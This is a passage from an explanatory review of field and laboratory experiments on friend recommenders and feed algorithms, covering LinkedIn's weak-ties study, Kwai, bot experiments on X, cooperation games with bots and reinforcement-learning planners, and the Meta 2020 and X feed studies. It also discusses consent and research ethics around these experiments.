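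Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed and a ranking that favors posts with appeal across political divides. The improvements were modest, and some remedies made the problems worse. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme posts more prominence. The researchers suspect the cause is a loop in which people repost what provokes them, reposts bring followers, and followers bring more reposts. If so, changing a friend recommender or a ranking formula would help less than the other models imply, because people would create much of the inequality and clustering even without these algorithms.

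It is hard to know how far to trust this. Anyone can trace a surprising result in the Friedkin–Johnsen model through the algebra, as with Ana and Dina, but no one can do that with a language model's decision to repost something. Larooij and Törnberg made this criticism themselves in a review of such simulations the same year. They found that many studies checked their simulated users only by asking whether the behavior looked believable, and argued that language models may worsen the long-standing problem of validating simulations against real data. Language models are also trained on a lot of writing about social media, including complaints about partisan quarrels and echo chambers. Their simulated users might quarrel because people do, or because the training text describes social media users as quarrelsome, and a realistic-looking network is consistent with either explanation.

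## Experiments that changed whom people were connected to

A platform can test a friend recommender by giving different suggestions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference too large to be luck comes from the suggestions. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) used experiments of this kind that LinkedIn ran on "People You May Know" between 2015 and 2019. More than 20 million members took part, and during the experiments they formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. These totals cover all the members' activity, most of which would presumably have happened under any version of the software.

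The researchers wanted to test a theory that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1973. As MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment* explains, the theory is that close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, so a job seeker learns more from acquaintances. Large studies of Facebook users later seemed to find the opposite, because a strong tie was more likely than a weak one to precede a move to the same company. But that pattern could arise even if ties had no effect. For example, two people who studied the same subject and share dozens of contacts might well end up at the same company without ever having met.

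### Measuring what a new tie is worth

LinkedIn's engineers changed parts of the recommender's score, such as the weights on its predictions, and added new sources of data. The number of mutual connections is one of the most important inputs to the score, so some versions led members to form more weak ties than other versions did.

The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages two people exchanged after connecting. The other was the overlap between their contacts:

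$$\text{strength}_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{D_i+D_j-M_{ij}-2}$$

M is the number of connections that members i and j share, and D is each member's total number of connections. Subtracting 2 removes i and j from each other's lists. This is the Jaccard index again, applied to two people's contacts instead of two groups' members. If Ana and Dina have 100 connections each and share 10, the strength of their tie is 10/188, or 0.05. If they share 50, the strength is 50/148, or 0.34.

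The researchers counted a job move when a member joined a company where a connection had already worked for at least a year, provided the two had been connected for at least a year. The move counted whether or not the connection helped. For example, it would count if Ana joined Dina's company after seeing an advertisement on a bus.

To estimate how much each kind of tie contributed, the researchers used a method called instrumental variables. Suppose that one version of the recommender gives the average member 0.4 more weak ties and 0.1 more strong ties than the usual version does, and nine more members per 10,000 change jobs. Another version gives 0.1 more weak ties and 0.4 more strong ties, and six more members per 10,000 change jobs. The only values that fit both results are 20 job moves per 10,000 weak ties and 10 per 10,000 strong ties. The calculation uses only the differences that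 random assignment created, so it leaves out ties that members formed for their own reasons.

The method also assumes that the versions affected jobs only through the ties. LinkedIn did not change its job recommendations or job search in these experiments, and the researchers found little change in how much members posted or messaged. But a version that suggested people with fewer mutual contacts might also have suggested more senior people, for example. The method would then attribute to weak ties a benefit that came from seniority.

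Strong ties looked more useful in the simple correlation in LinkedIn's data, as they had in the Facebook studies, but the experimental estimate reversed this. A new tie became more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual connections rose from zero to about ten, and less likely beyond that. Natasha Singer reported in the *New York Times*, in an article the NZ Herald reprinted in 2022, that members who received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to move to a new connection's company as members who received more suggestions of strong ties. When the researchers measured strength by messages, the weakest ties led to the most job moves and the strongest to the fewest, with little difference in between.

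The curve comes from comparing individual ties formed during the 2015 experiment, almost all of them in the United States. Comparing members, with all of each person's ties added up, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to distinguish the effects of weak, medium and strong ties. The chance that any one tie led to a job was also well below 1 percent, so the doubling was a small absolute increase.

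The effect of weak ties also varied by industry. New weak ties led members to apply for more jobs in industries that use a lot of software, suit remote work or have adopted more robots. Strong ties led to more applications in industries that rely less on software and robots. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT News that a wide range of contacts is more useful in digital industries because they change quickly, but said the reason needs more research. Rajkumar and colleagues describe this as a difference in job mobility, but they measured only applications. The comparison used the 2019 experiment, which had ended too recently for them to count job moves that take a year or more to appear. Applications are weaker evidence of mobility, since weak ties might lead people to apply for many jobs they don't get.

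These results matter for choosing what a recommender should optimize. One that ranks people by mutual contacts will put someone with 40 ahead of someone with ten, although the second would probably be more useful to a job seeker. LinkedIn used the results in other features, such as a tool that tells members when a connection is hiring. But when the study came out, the NZ Herald reported that the findings had not led the company to change "People You May Know".

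### What LinkedIn's members knew

LinkedIn did not notify members before it ran the experiments, according to UPI (2022). Michael Zimmer, who directs a center on data and ethics at Marquette University, said the findings suggested that some users had better access to job opportunities than others. He said researchers should consider such long-term consequences before they run similar experiments.

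The bioethicist Craig Klugman went further in The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*. Informed consent means that people know the risks and alternatives, can ask questions and can refuse. Klugman calculated that members would have had to read 46 pages of legal documents to learn that LinkedIn could experiment on them, and they could refuse only by closing their accounts. As a private company, LinkedIn was not bound by American rules on human research, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics board had approved the study. Klugman argued that participants should still at least know they are participants. If knowing in advance would spoil the result, researchers can tell them afterwards, but LinkedIn did not.

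LinkedIn responded that it had followed its user agreement, privacy policy and members' settings, and that the researchers had worked "without any experimentation on members." Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and the study's first author, said the work used historical data and that "Everyone on LinkedIn was better off, and no one worse off." The journal *Science* said it and its reviewers had understood that the user agreements covered the experiments.

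LinkedIn assigned members to different versions of the recommender at random, so these were experiments, even though the engineers' purpose was to improve it and the researchers analyzed the results afterward. MIT News also reports that the research group had the idea for the project first, and that one of its members then joined LinkedIn and had the chance to engineer the experiment. This account is hard to reconcile with a purely historical analysis, at least for the 2019 experiment.

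Rajkumar's claim that nobody was worse off conflicts with the study's own result. At least two versions led members to form fewer weak ties than the usual software did, and the study found that such ties help people change jobs. The loss to each person would have been tiny. Suppose a version led 900,000 members to form 180,000 fewer weak ties, or one fewer for every five members, and each tie had a 0.2 percent chance of leading to a job. The version would then prevent about 360 job moves, and nobody could say which members had missed out. LinkedIn could fairly respond that its usual software also affects people's prospects and that it can't find out how without experiments. This is a good argument for running the experiments, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret from the people in them.

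Other researchers have obtained consent for an experiment on social media and jobs. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, candidates for academic jobs in economics during the 2022–2023 hiring season agreed to take part before researchers promoted some of their papers on Twitter. The consent form described the promotion. Asking the 20 million people in LinkedIn's experiment would have been harder, and those who agreed might have differed from those who refused. But LinkedIn could have published a notice and let members opt out.

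### Friend recommendation on Kwai

The LinkedIn experiments compared versions of a recommender, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *People You May Know*, studied the effect of friend recommendation itself in a large randomized experiment on the video app Kwai. Recommendations made users' personal networks (each user's contacts and the ties among them) larger, denser, more diverse and more reciprocal, meaning that more of the ties ran in both directions. These effects accumulated over time.

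A network can become both denser and more diverse, because density measures only the share of pairs of a person's contacts who know each other. If Ana's contacts are Ben, Cai and Dina, and only Ben and Cai know each other, one of the three pairs is connected and the density is one third. If Ana adds Eve, who knows Ben and Cai, three of the six pairs are connected and the density rises to one half. If Eve also lives in a city where Ana knew nobody, the network has become more diverse by location. If a study reports only one of these changes, the same recommender could appear to narrow or widen people's circles, depending on which change it reports.

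The increase in density agrees with simulations in which suggestions close triangles, and here the users were real.

Recommendations also led Kwai's users to post more, watch more and interact more with others, which suits a company that earns money from attention. The effects were larger for younger users, men, people in big cities and users who had only begun to build their networks. Wang and colleagues say that such findings could help platforms customize friend recommendations for different groups. If a platform did this by giving the most suggestions to the people who respond most, older and rural users would probably receive fewer, even though they might have the most trouble finding contacts by themselves.

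### The effect of showing a mutual friend

Friends of friends often become friends, perhaps because they have similar interests, because they keep meeting at the mutual friend's parties, or simply because knowing that they have a friend in common makes them more willing to connect. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) isolated the last reason with an experiment on X.

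The researchers created bot accounts that looked like ordinary people. Suppose one bot, Max, follows Ben, and Ben follows back. The researchers then look for someone who follows Ben but has no other link to Max, such as Ana, and randomly assign her to one of two conditions. In the first, Ben still follows Max when Max follows Ana, so if Ana opens Max's profile, she sees Ben among Max's followers. In the second, Max removes the tie beforehand by briefly blocking and then unblocking Ben, so Ana sees no mutual contact. The researchers then record whether Ana follows Max. They did this with thousands of real users, and in some other comparisons used a bot that had never had a tie to the mutual contact.

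A visible mutual contact made people 35 percent more likely to follow the bot back, so if 10 in 100 people would have done so without the mutual contact, 13 or 14 would with it. The effect was larger for people who had interacted more with the mutual contact. It was much smaller than the difference researchers usually see in existing networks between how likely friends of friends and other pairs are to be connected. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that shared interests and other factors explain part of that difference.

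Max did not exist, so he was an equally unsuitable contact in both conditions. The mutual contact therefore raised acceptance without improving the match. When a platform lists mutual friends under a suggestion, some users will accept because of the list, and the platform will record these acceptances as successes. A model trained on those records may then overestimate how well mutual friends predict a good match and suggest more friends of friends, again with their mutual friends listed. An engineer could check for this by hiding the list from a random group of users and seeing which suggestions they still accept.

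The experiment measured only whether people followed back, a small commitment that takes one tap, so it does not show that the cue leads to conversation or friendship. The researchers registered their plan before analyzing the data, but they deceived the people they studied. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* warns that bots posing as users raise ethical issues, and adds that platforms are making such experiments increasingly difficult.

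Shared politics has a much larger effect than a mutual contact. *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with bots that supported either the Democrats or the Republicans. Users were roughly three times as likely to follow back a bot that shared their party. In the models, suggestions tend to increase segregation when people have this kind of preference. A recommender that ignores politics could therefore still produce politically similar ties if users turn down most suggestions of people with different politics.

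A field experiment at a conference links the mutual-friend cue to inequality in how connected people are. De Vaan and Wang, in *Micro-Structural Foundations of Network Inequality*, made opportunities to meet contacts of contacts highly visible to some randomly chosen attendees and obscured them for others. When the opportunities were obscured, the tendency of well-connected people to become even better connected almost disappeared. The models predict this, because someone with many contacts also has many contacts of contacts. If the result holds on large platforms, a company could reduce inequality by changing what it displays, without changing how it ranks people, though fewer invitations would probably be accepted.

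### Diverse contacts and staying on Twitter

In 2012, Johan Ugander and colleagues proposed that people's choices depend on how varied their contacts are, as well as how many. Under this theory, someone is more likely to take up running if two university friends and two colleagues run than if four university friends do. Several studies found that users with more varied contacts were also more active on social platforms. Variety may make a platform more useful, or the kind of person who has varied contacts may use it more anyway.

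Ugander was also part of the team that tested the idea by experiment. Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, started with 4.2 million people who joined Twitter in 2016. They measured how similar two accounts were by the overlap between their followers:

$$\text{sim}(v,w)=\frac{\text{followers of both}}{\sqrt{\text{followers of }v\times\text{followers of }w}}$$

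If one account has 100 followers, another has 400, and 20 people follow both, their similarity is 20/200, or 0.1. A new user whose contacts had low average similarity counted as having a diverse network.

Twitter's software produced dozens of candidates for each new user, and the researchers sorted these into clusters of similar accounts. They could build varied lists for only about 500,000 users, or 12 percent, because the candidates for most of the others did not form enough large clusters. They randomly assigned these users to four groups. For three of the groups, the first 20 suggestions came from one cluster, from two clusters (ten each) or from three (seven, seven and six). The fourth group saw Twitter's usual list. The researchers then measured whether each user visited Twitter at least once between 90 and 120 days after joining.

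Most people followed some suggestions, ignored others and added accounts of their own, which blurred the differences between the conditions. The researchers therefore focused on the roughly 2 percent who followed exactly the top 20 accounts, many of them by pressing a "follow all" button. Among these users, average similarity was 0.084 with one cluster and 0.051 with three. Retention was about the same in both conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the overall retention rate of such users. The numbers of posts they wrote and liked also did not differ significantly.

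The older correlation did appear in Twitter's data, where users with more diverse networks were more likely to stay. It was much weaker among the 12 percent of users who could have received either kind of list. Su and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes mainly from differences between the people who form diverse networks and those who don't.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on the people it studied, but they were an unusual group. Someone who follows 20 accounts with one tap may care less than most people about who those accounts are. Users also chose whether to press the button after seeing their list, so the groups were no longer strictly random. The researchers point out that between 1.8 and 2.1 percent of users pressed it in every condition, and that the groups had nearly the same mix of countries, languages and devices.

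If the Twitter result holds more widely, a company that judges its recommender by retention has no reason to suggest diverse contacts. The LinkedIn study suggests that such contacts may still benefit users, since people with fewer mutual connections often belong to different circles. A careful experiment that found no difference in retention could therefore miss an effect on users' chances of getting a job.

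### Software that chooses ties in cooperation games

On the platforms, researchers could change suggestions only for scattered individuals, but in laboratory-style experiments they can create many small, separate networks and try a different kind of software in each. For *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited 1,024 people online and divided them into 64 groups of 16. Each group started with about 30 percent of its possible ties.

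Each player began with one dollar and played 30 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. In each round, a player could either cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents, or defect, paying and giving nothing. Players had to make the same choice for all their neighbors. A player whose five neighbors all cooperated would receive 50 cents, and would keep all of it by defecting but only 25 cents by cooperating. Everyone would earn more if all cooperated than if all defected, but each player would earn more in any single round by defecting.

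After each round, the software picked 5 percent of the pairs. One person in each pair, knowing what the other had just done, could then make or break their tie. In most conditions the researchers also added 16 bots, each connected to one player. Some bots only played the game, either always cooperating or copying their neighbor's last move. Others always cooperated and also offered their neighbor a chance to change a tie with another player, but the neighbor could refuse.

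The researchers compared three rules for these offers, with eight groups playing under each. Under the "random" rule, the bot chose the other player by chance. Under the "engaged" rule, it offered a new tie to a cooperator. Under the "disengaged" rule, it offered to cut a tie to a defector.

| Condition in Shirado and Christakis's experiment | Players cooperating at the start | Players cooperating at the end |
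|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random offers | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offers of ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offers to cut ties to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The bots that only played the game did not stop cooperation from declining, whichever way they played. Offers to cut ties to defectors worked because people cooperated more when they had more cooperative neighbors and less when they had more neighbors overall. Losing a defector left a player with fewer neighbors but just as many cooperators. When bots made these offers, cooperators gathered in clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors. These groups lost ties at first, but by the last round they had about as many as the groups without bots. The method also worked when players knew which neighbors were bots and which offers came from them.

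In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five ties. If a player connected to the bot defected, the bot left that player and connected to a cooperator. If the player cooperated but had a neighbor who defected, the bot offered to cut the tie to that neighbor. If the player and all the player's neighbors cooperated, the bot offered the player a tie to another cooperator. The bot substantially raised cooperation in a group of 16. It eventually spent more than half of its time offering ties to cooperators, the same kind of offer that had failed when 16 bots made it from the start. By then, however, it was introducing cooperators to one another, whereas the earlier bots had often connected defectors to people they could exploit.

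In 2023, Kevin McKee and colleagues trained a "social planner" to find its own rules instead of using ones designed by people. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries many actions in simulation and learns which ones lead to a higher score. The planner recommended making or breaking ties in groups of 16 people who played a cooperation game for real money. At the end, 77.7 percent of players were cooperating in 13 groups with the planner, compared with 42.8 percent in 11 groups whose ties never changed. The researchers also tested earlier strategies that separate defectors from cooperators in 24 groups.

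The planner learned a more conciliatory strategy toward defectors, moving them into small neighborhoods made up mostly of cooperators, which encouraged them to cooperate too. In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, introducing defectors to cooperators made cooperation collapse, but their bots only added ties, so a defector could collect more and more cooperative neighbors to exploit. The planner could also remove ties and keep the neighborhood small. In Shirado and Christakis's data, having few neighbors and having a high share of cooperators among them were both associated with cooperation, so the same conditions may explain cooperation in both studies.

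In both studies, the players did not choose cooperation as the goal, and the game defined cooperation exactly. On a real platform, a person who seems uncooperative may be busy, shy or in disagreement with the majority, and software that encouraged others to cut ties would isolate that person. Shirado and Christakis call their method a form of ostracism and warn that tightly knit groups could increase groupthink and echo chambers. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) expect that deep learning could further increase cooperation, but they consider it risky to let opaque algorithms shape human ties, because of side effects such as polarization.

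Later studies examine related problems, often without human participants. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner that divides resources among simulated players but does not change their ties. The researchers then reduce what the planner has learned to simpler rules that people can read, based on the available resources and each player's number of ties. Such rules would partly address the concern about opacity. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis show mathematically that cooperation is highest when software agents make up an intermediate share of the network, so adding more agents can reduce it.

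Language models could also arrange introductions, since they can read what people write about themselves. *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* gives some indication of which ties they might favor, although it tested how models chose their own contacts, not how they introduced people to each other. In one test, the researchers built networks of 50 members in two equal clusters, linking half of the pairs within each cluster and a tenth of the pairs across clusters. On average, two members of the same cluster would share about six contacts, and members of different clusters between two and three. The models tended to choose members with whom they shared many contacts, which would mostly keep new ties inside a cluster. A model that made introductions this way would favor people with many shared contacts, as existing friend recommenders do, unless its designers gave it a different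 goal.

### Whole networks and long periods

The platform experiments changed suggestions for only some users of a shared network, which can make a tie look more valuable than it would be if everyone had one. Suppose ten people apply for one vacancy and only Ana knows someone at the company. Her tie improves her chances at the expense of the other nine. If software gave all ten a contact there, none would gain an advantage. The LinkedIn study therefore doesn't show how many more people would find work if the company suggested weaker ties to everyone. People in one group can also affect outcomes in the other, which can distort the comparison between them.

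Changes in personal networks can't be added up to describe the whole network. On Kwai, the typical user's personal network became denser and more diverse, but the platform as a whole could have become more or less divided, depending on which clusters the new ties joined. To measure the effect on a whole network by experiment, researchers need several networks that are largely separate from one another. LinkedIn has more than a billion members, but they form a single network. Shirado and Christakis had 64 networks, but each contained only 120 possible pairs of players and lasted about 24 minutes.

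Slow effects are even harder to observe. Su and colleagues found similar results when they checked retention after six and twelve months, and the LinkedIn researchers followed some ties long enough to see people change jobs. But in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, inequality rose only after the suggestions had stopped and many newcomers had arrived. To test that prediction, a company would have to switch off its friend recommender in some regions, leave it on in others, and follow the people who joined afterwards, probably for years.

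## Experiments that changed what the feed showed

A feed experiment changes whose posts a person sees without directly changing their ties. Ana might see more of Dina's posts and fewer of Ben's for three months while staying friends with both. Researchers have used these experiments mainly to study whether a different feed changes people's political opinions or makes them less hostile to the other side. Most of the experiments also measure how much people use the platform. Few report whether people end up following different accounts, although a new tie can outlast the experiment.

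### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Three of these changed Facebook's main feed for about three months, with roughly 23,000 people in each. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for some users of both apps (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one hypothesis was that this would reduce polarization over political issues.

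Guess and colleagues found that switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. These users did spend substantially less time on the platforms, and they saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. In another experiment, removing reshared posts did not detectably change opinions. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result for removing political advertisements for six weeks before the 2020 US election.

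Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that came closest to altering people's ties, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups whose politics probably matched the user's own, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. The average person in this group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources with opposing politics.

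The time people spent on Facebook did not change significantly. But they were more likely to like, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to respond to each post from the other side. A feed ranker that learns from engagement would therefore probably start showing more posts from like-minded friends again.

The experiment didn't detectably change any of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). As possible explanations, they note that political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw, that people rarely change their minds during a heated campaign,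 and that the experiment couldn't undo years of earlier use. They also suggest that adding like-minded content might increase polarization more than removing it reduces it.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

Meta changed Facebook's algorithm while these experiments were running. After the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that these measures distorted the comparison with the chronological feed by altering the algorithmic feed, which was the control.

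Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped the experiment. They conclude that the temporary measures may explain a considerable part of the reported difference, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation to the same degree.

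A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, without them. That is still 22 percent below the chronological feed, about half the reported difference of 41 percent. The figure is only indicative because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election falsehoods may have masked some of the measures' effect.

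Guess and colleagues respond that their original paper acknowledged that the results might have differed under another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the control condition changed partway through the experiment and that the paper did not report this. Both points can be true. Random assignment still makes the comparison a fair test of the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn, but that algorithm was unusual. The objection matters less for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups used an algorithmic feed and the emergency measures presumably affected both.

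### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years. If its main effect comes early, removing it later might show no effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, without X's cooperation. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those accounts' posts and added posts from strangers. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two settings, and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

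About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, so random assignment created two experiments, one among people used to the algorithm and one among people new to it.

| Outcome in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
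| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative toward Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on changed all of these outcomes. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them, even though that experiment had about three times as many people. Switching it on shifted opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

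The researchers used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed, chronological and algorithmic. News organizations supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 percent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent of the feed and liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Liberal posts remained about twice as common as conservative ones, but the mix shifted toward conservative posts, and opinions shifted in the same direction.

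The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched the algorithm off did not differ significantly from people who had kept it on in the kinds of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that users keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm after they stop using it.

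This would turn a temporary effect of the feed into a lasting change in the network. Suppose the algorithm shows Ana a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows the account. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows the accounts she follows. Software that suggests people by tracing chains of follows can now also suggest the activist to people connected to Ana. The feed ranker has in effect worked as a friend recommender, though Ana never saw a list of suggestions.

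Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this by comparing the chronological feeds that participants in both groups saw or would have seen. After seven weeks, these feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts and 28 percent more by conservative activists for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. Only 599 participants across the whole study supplied feeds at the end, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

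The claim that people kept following these accounts is an inference. The researchers collected the lists only once, and nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who gave up the algorithm followed the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it, as one would expect if few of them unfollowed anyone. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from 556 people who had earlier chosen the chronological feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Reweighting the data to allow for such differences did not change the political results, but people who choose their own feed settings may differ in less visible ways, such as how much they want to control what they see.

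The chronological feed can still redistribute attention among existing ties. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to this feed, letting users see only prominent accounts they have already reposted. In the simulation, engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across those accounts, so neglected ones get a larger share. The simulated switch does not remove any accounts that the algorithm helped people find.

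### When the recommender adapts

The effects of a change in the feed can also persist because of what the software learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform, where a campaign altered the ranking of at most one in 400 recommendations, or about one video a day for the average user. Total use rose by about 2 percent that week and nighttime use by nearly 15 percent, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks.

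The study attributes this to the recommender adapting to the intervention. As with Ben's posts in Ana's feed, when someone watches an inserted video, the software becomes more likely to show similar ones. The researchers inserted about one video a day, but the platform's software may have added many more in response. This adaptation complicates any experiment that edits a feed while the company's ranker keeps learning from what participants do. A small edit can also have a large effect on use without creating any ties.

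### Changing which political posts people see

Switching users to a chronological feed changes everything about the ranking at once, so it can't show which part of the algorithm caused an effect. A more direct approach is to identify what engagement ranking promotes and then change only that. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version 2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts the algorithm had chosen for them and posts a chronological feed would have shown. The algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users reported that these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, so a click on an infuriating post is poor evidence that the reader wanted to see it. The study compared two selections of posts and did not test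 the effects of seeing either one for months.

Testing changes to a feed on a real platform usually requires the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give, as Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues worked without it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), using a browser extension that intercepted X's feed and reordered it before it reached the screen. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party's supporters and support for undemocratic practices. The software counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them.

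The researchers ran two experiments involving 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which increased exposure by 23 percent.

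On a 0-to-100 scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, so the real effect could be almost nothing or about twice as large. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading the feed, but there was no detectable change in the survey afterward. A small increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a much larger reduction. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding such content has a larger effect than removing it, although the two experiments had different participants and imprecise results.

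The changes had no significant effect on time spent, new posts, reposts or likes. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, X could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. The main results do not cover follows, so it's unknown whether participants also began to follow calmer accounts, which might have preserved the effect after they removed the extension.

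Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and to six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which promoted constructive posts, demoted hostile ones, replaced political posts or added news. Averaged over the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by 1.5 degrees. Only two rankings had significant effects individually. One both promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and the other added news.

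Daily use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while use of X rose by 0.32 minutes, or about 20 seconds. The increase suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize the time these desktop users spent there. People rated their experience on the platforms slightly worse. The researchers' summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that this may be because they had not tested the rankings enough with users, or because news about the other party is depressing. Users' knowledge of the news didn't measurably improve, even when the software added news to their feeds.

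The evidence for lower polarization is encouraging but limited. Three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly, including polarization, which barely reached significance. The short surveys inside the feed, which had shown the clearest effects in Piccardi and colleagues' study, showed none here. The final attitude survey drew only 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

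### Why null and positive results can both be right

The apparent conflict is partly a matter of size. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, well below the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out for Facebook's adult users. But Nyhan and colleagues calculate that they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 among their own participants. For those people, the difference more likely comes from what each experiment changed. Demoting a like-minded friend hides all kinds of posts, including holiday photographs as well as any insults about the other party, whereas the later experiments targeted particular kinds of posts.

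How much of a feed an experiment can change also depends on the platform. Political and social topics made up about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X before the intervention, though the study excluded people who saw very little political content. On Facebook in 2020, such topics made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw. The same rule for demoting hostile political posts would affect far fewer posts in a typical Facebook feed.

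Whether a study finds an effect can depend on which outcomes it measures. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party identity and affective polarization, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. But their participants changed their minds about a war and a set of criminal investigations, current events on which opinions may have been less fixed. An algorithm can also shift opinion toward one side without making people dislike the other side more, so finding no effect on polarization is weak evidence that the algorithm didn't change opinions.

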